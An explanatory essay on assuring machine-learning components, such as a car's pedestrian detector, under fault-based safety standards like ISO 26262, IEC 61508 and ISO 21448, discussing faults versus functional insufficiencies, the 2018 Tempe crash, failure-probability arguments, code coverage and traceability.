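# Can machine-learning components be assured under fault-based safety standards? The case for performance-based safety arguments

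## What do fault-based safety standards assume, and what is different about a learned component?

Functional safety engineering deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as an airbag that fires during normal driving or a controller that leaves a reactor under pressure. Three standards dominate the field. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998, covers industrial equipment in general, and many sector standards derive from it. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. In civil aviation, DO-178C covers airborne software and is used alongside rules for the aircraft's systems as a whole. All three were developed for systems whose behaviour engineers design and write down in advance.

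Manufacturers now also build safety-related systems around learned components, whose core is a model that gets its behaviour from training on data. Assuring such a component means giving good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe it is acceptably safe in a stated use. It is an open question whether the existing standards can provide those reasons, or whether some must come from arguments based on measured performance.

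A car with automatic emergency braking shows the difficulty. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to the pedestrian detector, a trained neural network that outputs a box wherever it detects a person and gives each box a confidence score. Hand-written software then tracks the boxes from image to image, estimates whether the car is about to hit someone, and commands full braking if so. The system can cause harm by failing to brake for a person in the car's path, or by braking hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.

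### From fault to hazard

Fault-based safety standards share an account of how faults lead to harm. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, uses the ISO 26262 definition of a fault as an abnormal condition, in hardware or software, that can cause a failure. The fault can cause an error, which is a wrong internal state or value, and the error can cause a failure, which is the loss of the intended behaviour. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* adds that the intended behaviour is what the users require, which may differ from what the developers specified, so an incorrect specification can also lead to a failure.

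Suppose one cell breaks in the memory chip that stores the network's parameters. The broken cell is the fault. It gives one parameter a wrong value, which is the error, and the detector outputs no box for a person it would otherwise have found, which is the failure. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the guideline part of ISO 26262, treats the failure of a component as a fault of the larger system around it, so the chain continues one level up. The braking software receives no box and computes that the road is clear. The failure is a hazard only if the surroundings let it contribute to an accident, in this case when somebody is crossing the road.

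Aviation uses the word "error" differently. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, defines an error as a mistake by crew, mechanics or developers. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one.

Faults come in two kinds, and the standards treat them differently. Random hardware faults are physical breakdowns. Engineers can't predict when a particular chip will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate across many chips. No development process removes these faults, because every electronic part eventually fails. According to *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020), a note from the chip maker Texas Instruments, engineers can only detect them and possibly prevent them.

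Systematic faults are mistakes in specification, design or production. Texas Instruments gives the example of a car specified with square wheels. In the braking system, a programmer might swap the height and width of the image in the routine that prepares night-time pictures. Every car with that software release would misplace its boxes every night, and replacing the camera would not fix the error. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, uses the definition from IEC 61508, under which a systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate it.

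### A number for hardware, a process for software

When engineers built safety functions from hardware alone, functional safety was mostly about random failures. ISO/IEC recount that attention moved to systematic failures as software took over more of the work. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls that in the 1980s many automation and safety engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems at all. They found software less transparent than relay wiring and harder to verify, and they worried that a fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to answer these complaints. People now raise some of the same complaints about learned components, so the complaints alone do not show that assurance is impossible.

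Under these standards, engineers first list the hazards, judge how serious each is, and derive an integrity level, which grades the rigour required. IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SIL 1 to 4). ISO 26262 has Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL A to D), which depend on the severity of the possible harm, the probability of exposure, and how far the people involved can still control the outcome. Aviation grades failure conditions from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and the Wikipedia article on *AC 25.1309-1* lists the matching Design Assurance Levels (DAL), from E for the least severe to A for the most severe.

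For random hardware faults, the strictest grades come with very small numbers:

- At SIL 4, a function in frequent or continuous use must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, in a band that reaches down to 10⁻⁹, according to Lundteigen's table.
- At ASIL D, the target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a value that Infineon, another chip maker, reproduces from ISO 26262. Texas Instruments writes the same limit as 10 FIT, or ten failures in a billion hours.
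- For a catastrophic aircraft failure condition, FAA guidance gives an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, and adds that no single failure may bring the condition about.

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one failure in a hundred million hours. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would together have three or four such failures a year.

This arithmetic does not cover design mistakes. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, expressly tie the SIL figures to random hardware failures, and Texas Instruments notes that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both exclude systematic failures from the hardware calculation. This is because software does not wear out. A program with a mistake in it fails whenever the triggering inputs arrive, and how often they arrive depends on the world outside the program. Engineers therefore cannot calculate that frequency from a parts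 list, the way they can for resistors and memory chips.

According to FAA guidance, exhaustive tests and direct inspection can completely characterise the behaviour of a simple system. For a complex one, engineers either cannot determine all the states the system may enter or could never run all the tests. They may then use development assurance in place of a numerical failure rate. Development assurance is a planned set of activities for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, and its rigour depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction would be. For software, the FAA accepts DO-178 as a guideline for this work. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as Development Assurance Level A. Engineers therefore infer from the care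 taken in development that few mistakes remain in the software, without measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

The industrial and automotive standards both grade software techniques by integrity level. IEC 61508 highly recommends a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many slips, at every SIL, but highly recommends static analysis of error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces a comparable table for cars, in which independent parallel redundancy for handling software errors is neither recommended nor discouraged at ASIL A and B, recommended at C and highly recommended at D. ISO says cars have their own scale mainly because an ASIL concerns systematic safety first and adds probabilistic targets for the hardware, whereas IEC 61508 states a SIL in probabilistic terms.

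### The V-model and its premise

The development process usually follows the V-model, named for the shape of its diagram. Engineers work down the left leg, refining a general requirement into an architecture, then a detailed design and finally code. They then work up the right leg, testing the modules, then the integrated parts and then the whole system, each against the matching description on the left.

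Lundteigen works through the requirement that a chemical plant's software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. At the architecture level, pressure readings arrive through a safety input module, a particular safety controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output module commands the valve. At the detailed level, the reading comes from sensor PT-101, on a named node, rack, card and channel. A reviewer can compare any two neighbouring levels and check that the lower one does what the upper one requires.

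The whole safety argument depends on that check, because it lets an assessor trace a line of code back through design and requirements to the hazard it is meant to prevent. The check rests on an assumption that Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, identify in the left leg of the V, namely that engineers can specify a component's behaviour fully and verify each refinement against its specification. They add that aerospace practice makes the same assumption.

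### What training changes

The pedestrian detector is built differently. Developers collect images in which people have marked every pedestrian with a box. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the resulting boxes with the marked ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Nobody writes rules for recognizing pedestrians by features such as legs or coats. When the results are good enough, the developers freeze the parameters and install the network in the car.

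They also keep some images out of training and use them as a test set to estimate generalisation, which is how well the network performs on images it was not trained on. A network can fit its training images closely by picking up incidental detail and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. If the test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 9,800 of them, its miss rate is 2%. False alarms, where the detector draws a box where nobody is standing, are counted in a separate error rate.

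Such a figure holds only for conditions like those in the test set. Developers therefore state an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend the system to work, such as city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without snow. If that domain includes rainy evenings and the test set has none, the 2% gives no direct evidence about them.

In the V-model, the difficulty begins just below the top-level requirements. Salay and colleagues grant that engineers can state the requirement "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard, but the lower levels have no counterpart to sensor PT-101. A specification would have to settle cases such as a child on a scooter or a man bent double behind an open car boot. Salay and colleagues suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be inherently unspecifiable, since rules seem to capture human categories only in part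 and examples have to supply the rest. Partial rules still help. For example, a filter can discard any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall. Engineers can also specify what the training data must contain and check the collected images against that. But the training set still takes the place of the specification, and it is necessarily incomplete. Training also does not verify the model, because it is the process that fits the model to the training set, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

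Salay and colleagues name four features of machine learning that bear on safety. The first is non-transparency. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasts, a reader can find a node for the type of precipitation, but the parameters of a neural network don't correspond to anything as easy to interpret, so an assessor has little to inspect. The second is a residual error rate. A trained model is seldom fully correct even on its test data, and the estimate of its true error rate has only a statistical guarantee. Even if the estimate is accurate, the error rate over any finite stretch of driving may differ from it.

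Third, a learned component depends on a training set that covers only a fraction of possible inputs and may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative training set can contain few of them. According to ISO/IEC, more data can make this worse, because reinforcing a model with frequent observations can steer it away from behaviour that is less common but just as real. Fourth, training is unstable. It usually settles on one of many possible solutions, and a second run, even on the same images, may produce a model with quite different parameters but similar behaviour. This makes models hard to debug and parts of an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse after retraining.

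Lundteigen reaches a similar conclusion from an industrial perspective. The desired properties of safety software under IEC 61508 include a correct specification, freedom from intrinsic design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. She finds each of these hard to achieve with AI, and she interprets the current edition, published in 2010, as not permitting the use of AI.

Of the four features, the residual error rate fits the older standards least. Large conventional programs are also opaque, and their tests are also incomplete. But when a tester finds an input that makes conventional safety software give a dangerous output, the team is expected to treat it as a bug and remove it. The detector missed 200 pedestrians in its team's own tests. Retraining may fix some of these misses and introduce others, and the model that goes into the car will still have a miss rate above zero.

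### A missed pedestrian

One evening the car approaches a woman in a dark coat, half hidden by a parked van and with low sun behind her. The detector misses her and the car does not brake. Investigators find no failed part and no bug to correct. The memory has no broken cells, the camera passes its diagnostics, and the program code matches its design. The car's parameters are identical to those the developers released, training ran as planned, and the miss rate on the test set was within the agreed limit.

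ISO 26262 offers little guidance on how well a function works when nothing in it has broken. The 2011 edition excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems from its scope, even where separate performance standards exist, as for brakes and adaptive cruise control (ISO, 2011). The 2018 guideline part keeps the exclusion. A companion standard, ISO 21448, uses the term "functional insufficiency" for this sort of shortcoming, but the investigators still have to decide whether the missed detection of the woman is also evidence of a fault.

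## Is a wrong output from a trained model a fault?

Engineers give three answers to the investigators' question. Some call the missed detection a systematic fault, like a programming mistake. Others call it a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in something that is not broken. ISO's newest document on the subject says it can be either, depending on its cause.

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards. It follows a software vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that mistake appears in the software. In ISO 26262, the fault comes before the error. So two engineers can agree on everything that happened to the woman in the dark coat and still disagree about whether to use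 the word "fault". The choice has practical effects because a different standard applies to each term.

### The systematic fault view

The pedestrian detector's miss seems to fit the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learned component, like other software, always gives the same output for the same input in the same state. If the investigators feed the recorded image of the woman into the detector a thousand times, it will miss her every time. A new camera of the same type won't help, but retraining might, because it changes the design.

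Salay and colleagues looked for faults and failures unique to machine learning. They found that some of the faults earlier authors had catalogued for neural networks are ordinary software faults. For example, a neuron that randomly changes its connections during operation is a fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning, but they can only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, and most software failures are already incorrect outputs for some input. Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing ISO 26262 recommendations on failure analysis apply. They ask only for fault-detection tools suited to machine learning, such as a technique for tracing misclassifications to bad training data.

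This argument is convincing when the analysis traces the effects of a miss, because the braking software receives no box and the consequences are the same whether a bug or a weak model is responsible. Tracing the miss back to its cause is harder. A tester who finds a bug can usually point to the wrong line of code, but there may be no such line behind the detector's failure to detect the woman, since its output comes from all the parameters together. The detector also missed 200 people in its own tests. If each miss reveals a fault, the manufacturer is selling a safety system with known faults. If none does, because 2% was within the agreed limit, then a wrong output is not enough to establish a fault.

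ISO 26262 considers only systematic errors in software. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that all machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors too. Training can fairly be described as stochastic, but that does not make the frozen detector's errors random in the sense of ISO 26262, which reserves the term for hardware.

### The insufficiency view

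ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, or the technology may not perform well enough. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers faults that make a system deviate from it. But a system that has to perceive its surroundings can be dangerous without any such fault, and ISO says this applies particularly to machine learning.

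Calling an output a deviation requires a specification to compare it with, and the detector has no complete one. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes that engineers instead set constraints that allow some deviation on individual inputs. For pedestrians, these would state how far away and how well hidden a person can be before the detector is no longer required to detect them, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate.

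Suppose the team decides that the detector must find every pedestrian within 40 metres in at least one of any five consecutive images. A detector that misses the woman three times and finds her in the fourth image has met the requirement, although three of its outputs were wrong. If it misses her for two seconds, calling this a fault is somewhat more plausible, because the component has fallen short of a written requirement. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, sets a percentage instead. Its road-sign detector must find stop signs in 95% of the images in which one stands within 80 metres, so no single miss can breach the requirement.

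Whether an output violates a specification therefore depends on how the team wrote the specification, which makes this test a poor basis for a general rule. ISO gives a practical reason instead. It concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but says they need their own measures to complement those of ISO 26262. This is a good reason, because reviewing the detector's code would not have revealed the problem with the woman, whereas test drives into low sun might have.

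*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) finds that existing work tends to mix faults and functional insufficiencies when proposing improvements. Because insufficiencies have such diverse origins, the paper classifies the wrong outputs instead. An analyst can assign these outputs to perception or path planning without knowing the system's internals.

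### How an insufficiency leads to harm

Burton replaces the fault in the chain of fault, error and failure with an insufficiency of the trained model, such as poor generalisation. The chain starts with the cause of that insufficiency, such as a limitation of the training data or the network's architecture. The insufficiency has no effect until certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose it and the model gives an erroneous output. The system can act unsafely only if post-processing, the software that checks or corrects the model's output, then fails to compensate.

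The training images may have contained few people against a low sun, which left the network poor at detecting dark figures in glare. As a result, it draws no box around the woman when the sun is behind her. The tracking software can keep track of a pedestrian through a gap of a few images, but it can't do so here because it has never received a box for her.

The example fits Burton's warning that post-processing may filter out sporadic errors but has more trouble with consecutive ones, and that a missed object can be harder to catch than a false alarm. In his analysis of a pedestrian detector, the remedies for misses caused by poor generalisation are a balanced training set before release and comparison with other sensors in operation. Some misses may have no effective remedy in operation, in which case development has to do more to prevent them.

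The model leaves out faults in the hardware and software that execute the network, which Burton assigns to ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. Its weakest link is the first, from causes to insufficiencies, which Burton says engineers will have to establish partly by judgement and partly from statistical correlations. The supposed cause of any individual miss is therefore a hypothesis. The investigators could collect the missing photographs and retrain the detector, but even if it then found the woman, that would not quite confirm the hypothesis, because another training run on the old images might have found her too.

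### Five causes of one missed pedestrian

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) issued as a publicly available specification and already lists for revision, covers AI in road vehicles. Its scope names three sources of undesired behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. In the introduction ISO (2024) adapts ISO 26262 to risks from malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for risks from functional insufficiencies. The same missed pedestrian can therefore belong to any of the three classes. A natural reading gives this result:

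| Cause of the miss | Class | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in the memory that holds the parameters | Random hardware error | No |
| A bug in the code that rescales camera images | Systematic error | No |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Systematic error or output insufficiency | Yes |
| A rare posture absent from the training data | Output insufficiency | Sometimes |
| A requirement that never mentioned people away from crossings | Output insufficiency or systematic error | Yes |

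A stray particle can flip a bit in the detector's parameters without damaging the chip. Once the car restarts and reloads the parameters, the detector finds the woman it had missed in the recorded image. Nobody doubts that ISO 26262 covers this event.

The scaling bug is just as clear. Hawkins puts resizing in a pre-processing step ahead of the learned component, so if a rounding mistake squashes the picture, the network never received a proper image of the woman. Programmers can correct the routine without changing the model, but they should first check whether the same routine prepared the training images. If it did, the network learned from squashed images of people, and correcting the code only in the car could make detection worse.

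Labelling errors are harder to classify. Suppose the people who marked the training images routinely skipped pedestrians half hidden by vehicles, so that the network learned to treat them as background. Salay and colleagues count faults in the training set as genuine faults, and the annotators did break an instruction to mark everyone. Burton, however, lists limitations in the training data among the causes of insufficiencies. The pattern of the mistakes seems to matter. A reviewer can find and correct an entire category of missing people, much like a bug, but nobody could trace a particular missed detection to any one of a few hundred errors scattered over a million boxes. Kläs and colleagues rank label correctness among the most pressing issues in practice, and testing can fail to reveal the effect of bad labels. If the same annotators marked the test set, half-hidden people are unmarked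 there too, so overlooking them does not lower the detector's score.

Suppose the woman was bending over to free the wheel of a pushchair, and no training image showed anyone in that position. This looks like a performance insufficiency, with the unusual posture as the triggering condition. It looks more like a fault if the data specification asked for people bending over and the collectors failed to supply them, since engineers can check a data set against its specification. The classification then depends on how much the team wrote down, and the awkward result is that a vaguer data specification produces fewer faults.

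In the last case, the requirement covered only people at crossings, and every component met its requirement. ISO 21448 treats the omission as an insufficiency of specification, but functional safety engineers have long counted specification mistakes, such as the car with square wheels, as systematic faults. ISO 21448 could cover omissions in the intended function itself, and ISO 26262 could cover mistakes engineers make when they translate that function into detailed requirements, though the two may be harder to separate in real projects.

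### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car approached at 45 mph and the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which at that speed is more than 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2018), citing the agency's early findings, reported that the system classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

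By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking specifications. Uber's design also ruled out emergency braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. It relied on the operator, who was looking towards her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

Two months later, the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* stated that all aspects of the self-driving system had been operating normally and that there were "no faults or diagnostic messages" (quoted by KQED). If the NTSB had been looking only for faults, it could have closed the technical part of the inquiry there. According to documents it released in November 2019, the design had not included "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted by WHRO, 2019). Fortune (2019) likewise reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

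The final report rules out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. It also finds that Uber did not adequately manage the anticipated risk of the system's "functional limitations", including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. These limitations are close to what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies. Treating them as a cause changes the investigators' question from whether something broke to whether the company knew of a limitation and guarded against it.

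A missing requirement was only part of what went wrong in the Tempe crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also describes the limitation as one of the whole driving system. The crash is therefore stronger evidence that an investigation should not end at "no faults" than it is for any claim about trained models in particular.

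### Why a deterministic model can have a failure probability

The detector can have a 2% chance of failure even if it misses the woman every time it receives that image, because it is uncertain which images the car will meet. Safety standards set no probability targets for software, but systematic faults that survive development still add to the failure rate of the safety function. Engineers can try to estimate how often operation will activate these faults. Kläs and colleagues find this especially reasonable for learned components, because such faults are likely to remain in them and good estimation techniques exist for them.

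Burton gives the idea a mathematical form. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain. Let A(i) be true if the input satisfies the team's assumptions, for example that the lens is clean, and let G(i) be true if the system's output for that input meets the agreed guarantees. For any single input, G is simply true or false. The failure probability is

p = [sum of P(i) over inputs where A is true and G is false] ÷ [sum of P(i) over inputs where A is true]

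and the system is acceptably safe if 1 − p is at least as large as the acceptance criterion.

A detector's failure probability depends on both the model and its surroundings. If a detector misses every pedestrian in dark clothes against a low sun and nobody else, its failure probability is 0.2% in a town where one encounter in 500 is with such a pedestrian. With the same parameters, it is 0.02% in a town where the figure is one in 5,000. The probability can also rise in winter without any change to the software.

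Using a model outside its intended conditions also takes up part of the permitted failure probability. Kläs and colleagues imagine a stop-sign recogniser for German roads whose probability of missing a sign without warning may be at most 0.002. If 0.0005 of its uses fall outside the intended conditions, say because the car has crossed into France, they assume that all of those uses are failures. That leaves a permitted failure probability of about 0.0015 within Germany.

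P(i) is hard to determine. Burton admits that nobody can perfectly characterise the inputs of a system as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Determinism also makes errors cluster. Consecutive images of the woman are nearly the same input, so a detector that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the chance of ten misses in a row by raising a 2% miss rate per image to the tenth power. An aviation committee on learned components rejects such probabilities and regards a deployed model as either correct or not. This is true of the model on any single input, but it does not establish how often the model will encounter inputs it gets wrong.

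### What depends on the label

The label first determines which standard applies. If the model missed the woman because of a systematic fault, engineers work under ISO 26262, look for the mistake and correct it with the rigour the ASIL requires. If it missed her because of an insufficiency, they work under ISO 21448, look for triggering conditions and may also restrict the function, for instance by lowering the car's speed in certain weather. ISO's own overview of hazard causes assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

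How a team classifies a wrong output also determines whether its safety argument can include an error rate. ISO 26262 sets target rates only for random hardware faults, while ISO 21448 provides for acceptance criteria and validation targets to show that the system meets those criteria. A team that classes every miss as a systematic fault therefore cannot use the detector's 2% miss rate in its argument.

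Classing every miss as an insufficiency carries the opposite risk, because a tolerated error rate can hide ordinary mistakes. Suppose the rounding bug in the scaling routine raises the miss rate from 1.7% to 1.9% and the limit is 2%. The detector still passes, although correcting one line of code would let it detect some of the pedestrians it misses. Kläs and colleagues guard against this with a two-branch safety argument. The team must show both that the failure probability meets its target and that it has avoided and removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the second branch, the bug counts against the team even though the detector is within its limit.

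## Which requirements of the fault-based standards still work for a trained model?

Even a team that argues from measured performance has to find and remove ordinary faults. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists techniques for doing so, but it was written for software whose behaviour programmers code by hand. In 2017 Salay and colleagues checked which of these techniques engineers can still use on a trained model.

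### The audit of ISO 26262

"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" counts 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them at unit level, where engineers design and test individual components. The paper assumes that a project will confine machine learning to such components and connect them with ordinary code. It advises against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images into steering commands.

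They put each unit-level technique into one of three classes. Boundary value analysis is directly applicable, because testers choose inputs near a limit and check only the outputs. A walk-through, in which a developer takes colleagues through the code step by step, needs adapting, because they would learn little from reading a network's parameters. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes does not apply, because a trained model has nothing like variable names.

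About 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques (13 or 14) do not apply, regardless of how strongly the standard recommends them. Many others apply directly, including some that the standard highly recommends, though mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

Salay and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to a bias in Part 6 towards languages such as C, in which a program is a sequence of commands. The same bias makes it hard to accept functional or logic programming, so a poor fit with a rule does not always mean a gap in safety. They suggest that the standard instead state the intent of each rule, which for the naming rule is to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. This would make the standard easier to apply to other languages, but it would not help much with the detector, whose parameters are hard to understand however the rule is worded.

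The percentages also don't measure how well a technique works. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, read the audit as showing that engineers can use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques. They object that it does not examine how effective these techniques are against the failures and hazards specific to machine learning. Boundary value analysis is easy when a reactor has to trip at 10 bar, since testers can try pressures just above and just below. For an image, they first have to decide what the boundaries are, such as a person 40 metres away or one who is half hidden. Fault injection also counts as directly applicable, because testers can break connections in a network or change its parameters at random. That shows how the detector behaves after a memory fault, but no such fault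 was present when it missed the woman in the dark coat.

The audit covered the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011. ISO issued a second edition in 2018, so the exact counts may not hold for the current lists.

### The 2018 follow-up

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through Part 6 again, requirement by requirement, still in the 2011 edition. They list 83 methods, apparently because they include eight coding guidelines that the earlier count left out. They name two obstacles, the missing specification and parameters that people cannot interpret, and they estimate how much of the standard each obstacle disables. For each ASIL they added up the verification or testing methods that remain usable, counting a highly recommended method twice, and divided by the total for all methods. The averages over the four ASILs are:

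| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking a design or its implementation against the specification above it, for example by inspection or formal proof. Nearly all testing methods still work when nobody can see inside the component, but only about half work when nobody has written down what it should do. The pedestrian detector has both problems, and Salay and Czarnecki don't score that combination. Its score in each column can't be higher than the lower of the scores for the two separate problems, so at most about a quarter of verification methods and half of testing methods still work.

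They respond with amendments and new requirements. Under these, a team should choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and find out why each test passed or failed, since a detector can pass for the wrong reason. They also point out that Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, which makes every test failure serious at every ASIL. The detector with 200 misses in 10,000 would therefore need 200 separate assessments.

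### Code coverage

Testers of safety software measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of the three measures in Part 6, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

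Suppose the braking software contains the rule "if the time to impact is under 1.5 seconds and the confidence is above 0.6, brake". A test with an empty road never reaches the braking command, and the coverage report shows the gap. The testers add a case with a pedestrian close ahead and may find a mistake in the command. Coverage is useful here because the programmer gave different situations different paths through the code.

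A neural network handles different situations along almost the same path. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) gives the calculation for one neuron, the basic unit of a network, as

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x values come from the previous layer, the weights w and the bias b are parameters set in training, and σ is a simple function. A common choice is max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the neuron passes on 4. If they are 1 and 3, the sum is −2 and it passes on 0. The computer has run the same multiplications and additions both times.

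Programmers usually write a layer of such neurons as one matrix multiplication followed by the clipping step. Processing a single photograph of an empty road therefore executes every statement in this part of the program. Even if the compiler turns the clipping into a branch, the program will almost certainly take both sides of it, because some of the many sums are positive and others negative. One image gives the testers full statement and branch coverage, but it doesn't show them how the detector responds to a person in low sun. They would get the same coverage if someone replaced all the trained parameters with random numbers.

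Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes neuron coverage, under which a set of tests is complete if every hidden neuron has given a positive value for at least one input. The neuron above would count as covered after the inputs 3 and 1. Salay and Czarnecki think that such measures can serve the intent of the coverage requirement, provided that any test images a team adds also meet the team's data requirements.

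*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) is less hopeful. It argues that full MC/DC coverage is trivial for a network that uses the smooth function tanh, which contains no conditions, and intractable for one that uses clipping. Its more basic objection is that a condition in hand-written code stands for a situation the programmer had in mind, but nobody can give a neuron a meaning in advance. This seems right, because the fact that a neuron was active once, for a picture of a sunny car park, is little evidence that the detector works at dusk. The paper instead proposes dividing the possible inputs by driving conditions and measuring how many combinations of those conditions the tests cover.

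### Traceability

Engineers must also be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) says that a trace is often just a comment above a function with the number of the requirement the function implements. Traces make people think about why the code is there. If an engineer can't trace a function to any requirement, it may be unnecessary or do something unwanted. If no code traces to a requirement, somebody has probably forgotten to implement it.

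*Traceability and Deep Learning* (Borg, Englund and Durán, 2017) describes the resulting problem as traces that end in a deep neural network. An assessor who traced the requirement to find pedestrians to the code would find a routine that multiplies matrices and clips the results. Even if the routine is correct, it would be just as correct in a network for reading road signs. The network detects pedestrians because of the values of its parameters, which training changes in memory without changing the code. A program could link each parameter to the training images that influenced it most, but Aravantinos and Diehl consider such links useless in practice because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron.

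Better documentation would not close the gap. The aviation standard DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those from which a programmer can write source code without further information. If engineers could write such requirements for recognising a pedestrian, they could also divide up the task and program it by hand, but they use neural networks for tasks where that approach has failed.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the low-level requirements with the training set, the network's architecture and the settings of the training run, since the training software needs nothing else to produce the model. They also add a "domain coverage model" between the top-level requirement and the images, which breaks down the situations the requirement covers. Tracing every image to "urban roads" would not justify any particular image, so the developers divide urban roads into one-way streets,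 roundabouts and so on. For the pedestrian detector, one entry might be people beside parked vans in low sun. If no image traces to that entry, the developers have found a gap in the training set before the car is on the road.

They also want each version of the network linked to the previous one and to a score that shows an improvement, because developers arrive at a network by trial and error. They admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper, and its authors printed the reviews. One reviewer objected that tracing requirements to the training set gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection is fair, because the traces can show why an image is in the training set but not what the network learned from it.

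### Specifying a pedestrian

Coverage and traceability work best when engineers have specified the component's behaviour in detail. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued that engineers cannot do this for many driver assistance functions. They contrasted these functions with anti-lock brakes, where physical models of the car are complete enough for engineers to derive a complete technical specification.

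Their example is the safety goal that a car must prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake. Nobody can verify this until somebody defines "unintended". It could mean that the brake activates when the system detects no obstacle. The engineers then have to define "obstacle", perhaps as a certain kind of object on a certain course, and then define "object". Each definition relies on assumptions about the world, some of which will be false in some situations. An airbag designer, for instance, may represent an accident as a certain acceleration, but other events can produce the same acceleration, and the system cannot distinguish them from an accident.

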